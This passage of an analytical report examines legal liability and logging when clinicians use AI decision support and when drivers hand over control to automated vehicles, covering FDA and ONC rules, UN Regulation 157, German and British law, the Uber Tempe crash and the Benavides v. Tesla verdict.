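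In 2026 Bernstein's group tested whether jurors judge a radiologist less harshly if he reads a scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. The group reused its earlier hypothetical case, in which the radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged (Penn State, *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*). Nearly 300 mock jurors took part, in two groups (Radiology Business, *Medical malpractice and AI*). Nearly 75 per cent found that the radiologist had failed in his duty of care when he had looked at the scan once, with the AI's result, compared with 53 per cent when he had read it twice. AJMC (2026) cautions that the study cannot predict real verdicts, and that nobody knows whether a double reading would help when the AI misses the abnormality too.

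The second reading did not help the injured patient, so the jurors were rewarding diligence rather than results, which is roughly their role under negligence law. This makes the log important, because the hospital has to prove that the radiologist's first reading came before the AI's output was shown. A record of only the final report and the AI's output would not prove this. The software would have to save the radiologist's initial opinion, with the time, before displaying its output.

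### When clinicians must be able to review the basis

American law encourages software makers to let clinicians check the reasoning behind a recommendation, though it does so indirectly. Under a 2016 statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, some decision support is not a medical device and so escapes the FDA's oversight. To qualify, it must meet four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

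1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information of the kind that clinicians discuss, such as a diagnosis or a single test result.
3. It supports a professional's judgement with recommendations and does not replace it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not mainly rely on the software.

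For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's purpose, its inputs, the method and data behind it, and the results of its clinical tests. The screen should also show facts about the individual patient and flag any that are missing or look corrupted. The guidance is not binding, so developers may use another approach that achieves the same end.

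Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA cites *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated suggestion. This bias can lead people to follow bad advice, as Levitt did when the scan confirmed the dose, or to do nothing because no prompt appeared. The invented model that ranked patients with suspected heart trouble would almost certainly be a device on this ground, since the FDA's own example is software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours.

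Software must therefore be reviewable only if it is to avoid regulation as a device. Software that isn't reviewable can still be sold as a device if it has the evidence the FDA requires. A bleed detector is a device because it reads images, however well its output is explained. The fourth criterion, reviewability, thus doesn't cover the tools that clinicians have least time to question. This is defensible if the FDA's review is thorough, since a tested device may be safer than an explained one. It also means that a radiologist's lawyer cannot assume the software had to give reasons.

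The FDA issued the current version of the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a corrected one on 29 January. It did not seek public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The urgency of a decision no longer counts under the third criterion, only under the fourth, as FDA staff confirmed in a town hall (*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA, 2026). *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (Covington, 2026) considers the overall approach to urgent decisions unchanged and notes that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical". A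 warning about sepsis in the next six hours is surely time-critical, but a reminder about a blood test due this afternoon may or may not be.

### Federal rules on how the tools were built

From 2025, ONC's rules required certified health record software to have fields for standard facts about each decision support tool, a kind of product label known in the field as a *model card*. ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) counts 13 such facts for tools that apply published evidence and 31 for predictive models. The 31 included the training data, the uses the developer warned against, and the model's performance in outside tests. Developers also had to manage the risks of the predictive models they supplied.

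The October 2026 rule abolishes all of this from 28 December 2026. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises hospitals to review their contracts, because many of the capabilities ONC has removed will now depend on what customers can negotiate. Hospitals and clinicians had objected that they would have to vet AI tools themselves (Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026)). ONC may return to the subject in its next rule.

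According to the National Law Review, ONC based its reasoning partly on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. This is believable, since few doctors will read 31 fields between patients. But it is a poor reason to stop collecting them, because hospital committees also need them when deciding whether to buy a model, and investigators need them later to establish what the developer had disclosed and what the hospital could have known.

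In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis model from Epic, the largest American supplier of health records, on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, although it raised alerts on 18 per cent of all hospital stays. This was much worse than the developer had reported. A doctor who ignored one of those alerts had good reason to, though she probably could not have said what it was. A hospital that had seen outside test results might not have switched the model on.

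Users of tools that apply published evidence must still be able to give feedback. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) requires the exported data to include the intervention, the action taken, any comment, the user, the date and the location. This amounts to a small override log, but it doesn't include the software version or the screen. The feedback duty also doesn't extend to predictive models, whose behaviour is the hardest to reconstruct.

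### The liability sink

Lawton, Morgan, Porter and seven co-authors (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that the usual way of introducing AI reduces the clinician to a "sense check" on a machine's recommendation while leaving her legally accountable for the decision. She absorbs liability without enough understanding of the recommendation or practical control over how the system reached it. The idea is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, but it concerns who pays and who faces the tribunal as well as who gets the blame.

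English courts apply the *Bolam* test, under which a doctor can defend a decision by showing that responsible colleagues would have made it too (Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don't*). For a new tool, there may be no settled practice to appeal to. Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, describes the resulting bind: a doctor who rejects good advice risks an allegation of negligence, and one who follows bad advice may become the liability sink (Mondaq's *Doctors, bots and the buck*). Bernstein's results support the first risk. In *Accidental injustice*, Fotheringham and Smith (2024) go further and expect English courts to hold clinicians solely negligent for harms that began with a software defect.

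The standard argument for holding the clinician responsible is that somebody has to decide, and only the clinician sees the patient. Software has only the data that staff enter or sensors measure, whereas a clinician can see that a man is grey and sweating, or hear that he stopped taking his tablets last week. The FDA's criteria reflect the same assumption, since they describe a professional who weighs the recommendation along with other facts they know. Clinicians who could blame the software whenever it was wrong would also have less reason to check its recommendations against the patient's condition.

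The strength of this reply depends on whether the clinician has information that the software lacks. Levitt was holding a cup half full of tablets, and Vaught had a vial with a warning on its cap. Both had evidence of the error that no part of the system had, so it is reasonable to expect something of them. A radiologist who reads a scan with an AI is in a different position, because she has not met the patient and sees only the image that the AI also analyses. A doctor who gets a sepsis score calculated from forty measurements is in a similar position to the radiologist. She can examine the patient, but a good model will sometimes be right before an examination can find anything, and then she has no basis for overruling it.

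The reply also depends on the clinician having time for an independent check. A hospital that buys image-reading software so that each radiologist can read twice as many scans leaves no time for that check, so it is odd for the hospital to rely on it when a patient sues.

Many clinicians risk a disciplinary hearing and damage to their reputation more than their savings, because the National Health Service pays negligence claims against its hospital staff in England and American hospitals often pay for their employees. Vaught's case showed how serious these consequences can be.

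Lawton and colleagues would prefer to change the clinician's role so that the software supports her conversation with the patient, rather than leaving her simply to approve its output. Fotheringham and Smith favour pooling the risk through a common fund that compensates patients, along with detailed professional guidance on using AI. A fund would spare patients a long argument over fault. It would also reduce the pressure on developers to fix their products, unless each developer's contribution depended on the harm its software had done. Calculating that harm would again require records of which software version was running and what the screen showed, which hospital logs tend to leave out.

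## Handover of control in automated road vehicles

Unlike many hospital systems, cars that drive themselves on motorways must record which software was running and when the system asked the driver to act. This is required because control of the car passes between a person and a machine during a journey. The moment when control passes is called a *handover*, and who was in charge at the time of a crash may depend on whether the crash happened before or after it.

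These rules do not cover most cars with automated steering. A driver using driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, must watch the road at all times and remains in charge. A formal handover matters only when the driver is allowed to look away until the car signals them to take over.

### A handover under UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems. These steer, accelerate and brake at up to 130 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. Mercedes-Benz obtained the first approval in December 2021. The United States does not use the regulation.

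A handover leaves these traces:

| Step | What the driver sees, hears or feels | Entry in the data store |
|---|---|---|
| Driver switches the system on | A steering-wheel or car symbol marked "A" or "AUTO", and a second signal near the line of sight | Activation |
| System asks the driver to take over (a *transition demand*) | The signal flashes or changes colour, a picture shows hands on a wheel, and there is a sound or a vibration | Transition demand, with the reason |
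| Within four seconds of the request | Stronger warnings, including one the driver can feel | None required |
| Driver takes over | The signal goes out | Deactivation, with the reason |
| Or the driver does not respond for at least ten seconds | More urgent signals, as the car slows to a stop with its hazard lights on (a *minimum risk manoeuvre*) | Minimum risk manoeuvre |

The system has to keep driving safely while it waits for the driver to respond. It also stops any films or games on the car's screens, but it can't stop them on a phone. The driver isn't guaranteed ten seconds to take over, because the car may begin its emergency stop immediately after a severe failure.

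The car monitors the driver to check whether anyone can respond. It must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning and, within 15 seconds, prompts the driver to take over.

The driver can take over by pressing a button, by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. During a transition demand, the driver can also take over by just taking hold of the wheel, provided the car confirms that they are attentive, for instance because they are looking mainly at the road. Taking hold of the wheel is probably the most natural response, but it is not on the regulation's list of deactivation reasons that the store must record. An investigator might therefore be unable to tell from the entry whether the driver pressed a button or grabbed the wheel.

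When the system switches off, it must not switch to a more limited form of automated steering. This rule removes one source of mode errors, since a driver who has just taken over cannot wrongly assume that the car is still following the lane.

### The data store and the crash recorder

Each entry in the data store records the event, the reason for it, the date, and the time to the second. An investigator must also be able to identify the software that was running. The store must survive a crash of standard severity, resist tampering, and be readable through the car's diagnostic socket, and the manufacturer must provide instructions for reading it. The car may not begin to drive itself unless the store is working.

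An ordinary crash recorder, or *event data recorder*, is triggered by a strong enough impact and keeps a few seconds of data from around it, such as speed and braking. It can show that nobody braked, but not whether braking was the driver's job or the car's. The data store shows whose job it was but contains no speeds, steering angles or camera images. If a car has both devices, an investigator must be able to retrieve at least the last 30 seconds of control events alongside the crash recording.

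The data store also shares the weakness of the shortened pump log. It records that the car issued a transition demand, but not whether the lamp lit up or the loudspeaker worked. It also does not have to keep the evidence on which the car judged the driver attentive. The store's purpose helps explain these omissions. According to a report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, a UN working party agreed that the store's main aims were to monitor safety and identify when the system was in control. People could also use the data to decide liability, but this was secondary.

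In June 2026 the UN adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026)). The regulation, numbered 185 in GlobalAutoRegs's (2026) summary, covers cars, buses and lorries. Manufacturers must run a safety management system and present a *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026)). The rules also include data storage and monitoring of vehicles in service (ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*).

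When a car has no driver, the records have to help investigators decide whether responsibility lies with the manufacturer, the fleet operator or perhaps a remote supervisor. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

### German and British law

Regulation 157 leaves access to the data to national law. Germany regulates it in the Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)*, 2003), last amended in May 2026. Section 63a requires a car to store its position and the time, both from satellite navigation, whenever control passes between driver and system, the system prompts the driver to take over, or the system develops a technical fault.

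Authorities that punish traffic offences can ask for these data. After an accident, the car's keeper must arrange for them to be sent to anyone who needs them to bring or defend against a claim. The data must be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. The motoring club ADAC complained in *Fahrmodusspeicher für automatisierte Fahrfunktionen* that the section did not settle where the data would be stored or how the people entitled to them would access them in practice.

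German law also still treats the person in the driver's seat as the driver, even when the system is steering. Section 1b lets drivers turn away from the traffic, but they must stay ready to take over without delay if the system prompts them to, or if obvious circumstances show that it can no longer be used as intended. When the government proposed these rules, the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, objected that they shifted the remaining risks largely onto the driver (Bundestag). This affects injured people less, because the keeper is normally liable to them regardless of fault. The record matters more when the driver is prosecuted, or when the keeper's insurer tries to recover its payout from the manufacturer.

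Britain took the opposite approach in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Its second part, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), introduces the *user-in-charge*, a person in the car who is in a position to control it while an authorised system is driving. The user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. An authorised company, named in a public register, is responsible for that instead, according to Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The protection was not in force when the Act became law in May 2024, and the government said a year later that it planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

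In criminal proceedings, a user who relies on the protection must prove that the system was driving at the relevant time and that no transition demand had expired. The best evidence is in the car's data store, so a user who could not read it would be in something like the subpostmasters' position. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval body, does ask manufacturers to explain how to download the data and how long the car keeps them (*Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*).

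### Two seconds before or after a handover

In an invented case, a car is driving itself at 110 km/h towards a queue at roadworks. At 14:00:00 it signals the driver to take over but fails to slow down. She takes the wheel and looks at the road at 14:00:07, and the system switches off. In this example, the British protection is in force and the authorities have set a transition period of ten seconds.

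| Crash | British criminal law | German law |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:05, two seconds before she takes over | She is protected, because the system is driving and the ten seconds have not expired | She is the driver; the question is whether she should have taken over sooner |
| 14:00:09, two seconds after | She is protected only if the crash results from what the car did earlier and she then drove as well as could reasonably be expected | She is driving by hand and must take proper care |
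| 14:00:12, if she never takes over | She is not protected, unless the car broke its own requirements for dealing with a failed handover | She has very probably broken her duty to take over without delay |

The cause may be the same in the first two rows. At 110 km/h the car covers 61 metres in two seconds. If the driver needs one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², she will still be travelling at about 81 km/h at 14:00:09. The log would correctly show her in control, although no driver could have stopped in time.

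The British rule for crashes just after a handover sensibly judges the driver by what a careful and competent driver could have done in the circumstances. A rule based only on the last entry in the log would have blamed the driver. The log alone may not even establish how long the driver had to react, because Regulation 157 allows each recorded time to be wrong by up to a second. If the two times were wrong in opposite directions, a recorded gap of two seconds could be anything from zero to four. The store must keep events in the right order, but this doesn't establish the time between them.

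Experiments suggest that two seconds is rarely enough for a driver to take back control. In a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take over when there was no emergency. In an earlier simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over. People may move faster in an emergency, but they can take the wheel quickly without knowing what is in the next lane. Tracking where drivers are looking doesn't show whether they have understood the scene.

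There is still a good argument for a formal handover. Without one, every crash would lead to a dispute about the driver's state of mind, and a manufacturer could claim that its system had already given up control. Recording the time of the handover gives the driver and the manufacturer a common reference point. This works well if the law treats that time as the start of the inquiry into what the driver could do.

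### The test-car death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had the job of watching the road and intervening. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's logs and in-cabin video in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

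| Time before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.6 s | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", then decides on "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Finds her in the car's path and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 s |
| 0.2 s | Begins to slow and sounds an alert | Looking ahead |
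| 0.02 s | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The driver was technically in control when the car hit Herzberg, although she did not brake until 0.7 seconds after the impact. A log that recorded times only to the second could have given the handover and the collision the same timestamp. American regulators avoided this problem in their 2021 order on crash reporting, which covers any crash in which the automation was in use during the preceding 30 seconds.

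The log also shows serious faults in the software. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would keep crossing. Uber had not designed it to consider pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The one-second suppression was meant to prevent violent braking for false alarms, and it relied on the safety driver to respond to real hazards. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking would have avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

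Much of the evidence about Uber came from interviews and documents. A few months before the fatal crash, the company had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. It filmed its safety drivers but seldom reviewed the recordings. On the trip that ended in the crash, the safety driver, Vasquez, had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. Regular reviews might have revealed such habits earlier.

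The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to counter their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed these to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's impairment, her crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

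Only one of these parties faced criminal charges. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber as a company. The next year a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Investigators believed she had been watching a television show, but her lawyers said she was only listening to it and was looking at work messages. No jury decided the dispute because she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She received three years' supervised probation.

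### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph with Autopilot on while he bent down to find his dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo had a simple case against McGee, who settled a separate suit (Fortune, 2025). Their case against Tesla depended partly on what the car had detected before the crash, and Tesla said it did not have the data.

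Outsiders had complained for some time about access to Tesla's crash data. Fortune (2018) reported that Tesla stored the data in a proprietary format, so even the NTSB needed the company's help to read them. According to an order by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025), a car normally sent Tesla a "snapshot" of data after a crash, and the company indexed it under identifiers for the car's Autopilot computer and the trip. Anyone looking for the file therefore depended on Tesla to search its own servers.

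The plaintiffs instead hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had recovered data from damaged Teslas before, to examine a forensic copy of the contents of the car's Autopilot unit. Within minutes, he found the key data, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received it (FlowingData, *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling*, 2025). Tesla later told the court that it had the data on its servers after all, as Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*.

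It is less clear whether anyone at Tesla hid the data. According to a summary by Singleton Schreiber, a law firm for the plaintiffs, a Tesla software manager testified that the data had probably been deleted or moved by accident, but he could not say how or why. Tesla's lawyer admitted that the company had been "clumsy" but denied that it had deliberately concealed anything (ITC.ua's *Hacker recovers Tesla’s data cache from fatal 2019 crash*). Tesla may simply have been disorganised, but a company that benefits when a file stays missing has little reason to search hard for it, and the plaintiffs' loss would have been the same either way.

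The recovered data let experts reconstruct what the car had detected, including pedestrians and how far away they were. A data store of the kind Regulation 157 requires would have shown only that the automation was on and perhaps that the driver had intervened. That record would have helped Tesla more than the plaintiffs.

Tesla argued that McGee, a distracted driver, had caused the fatal Model S crash in Florida. He had also pressed the accelerator, which stopped the cruise control from braking. Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to trial because McGee's admitted fault did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She added that drivers might struggle to find the warnings about Autopilot's risks in the manual on the car's touchscreen (Stempel (2025), in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model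 S Crash*).

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which implies a total of about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, so the company owes roughly $243 million. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)).

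Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, with support from business groups (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*) and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia. The three states want the court to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation if it upholds the verdict (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, the limit would be about $128 million.

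The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The case was still open on 9 November, when Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

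### Testing the moral crumple zone

Tempe looks like a clear example of a moral crumple zone, because the state prosecuted only the person in the car. Uber had designed the software, switched off the backup brakes, removed the second crew member and left Vasquez to watch for rare faults alone at night. Bainbridge's work suggests that few people can do that task for long. The evidence was also lopsided, because a camera had filmed Vasquez's eyes but there was no comparable recording of the meetings at which Uber made those decisions.

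But a moral crumple zone requires an operator with little control, and Vasquez had more control than the last second of the log suggests. The NTSB thought that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact. Nobody made Vasquez look down, and although boredom can explain why a driver's mind wanders, it is a weaker excuse for looking at a screen. It is fair to hold her partly responsible, and the main objection is that only she was prosecuted.

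Benavides is stronger evidence against the idea as a general rule. The jury gave the driver the larger share of the blame, which is reasonable since he had taken his eyes off the road and pressed the accelerator, but it still held the manufacturer partly liable. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) describes the verdict as a departure from earlier cases, in which Tesla had succeeded in putting the full blame on drivers. The verdict also came after a hacker obtained data for the plaintiffs that Tesla said it lacked, and most injured people can't expect to find such help.

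Experiments on public opinion mostly support the worry about drivers. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about crashes in cars that a person and a machine controlled together. If only one of them made a mistake, people blamed that one more, but if both did, they blamed the driver more than the car. Niek Beckers and colleagues (2022) found that people mainly blamed the driver for crashes in partly automated cars, even though they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. This pattern of blame is very close to a moral crumple zone.

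Peng Liu and Yong Du (2022) found a bias in the other direction. Their participants blamed the automation and its makers more for causing a crash than they blamed the driver for causing a similar one. Both findings can be true, since Awad's result concerns crashes in which the driver and the automation both made a mistake, while Liu and Du compared crashes caused by the automation with crashes caused by the driver. All these studies used short written cases in which the facts were already settled. In a real case, people argue over whether the machine made a mistake, and the manufacturer may hold the evidence.

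A complete record can also justify blaming the driver. In July 2026 the NTSB reported on a Tesla that had crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The agency found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). This is strong evidence that the driver, not the software, made the car accelerate. It does not show whether the driver meant to press that pedal or mistook it for the brake.
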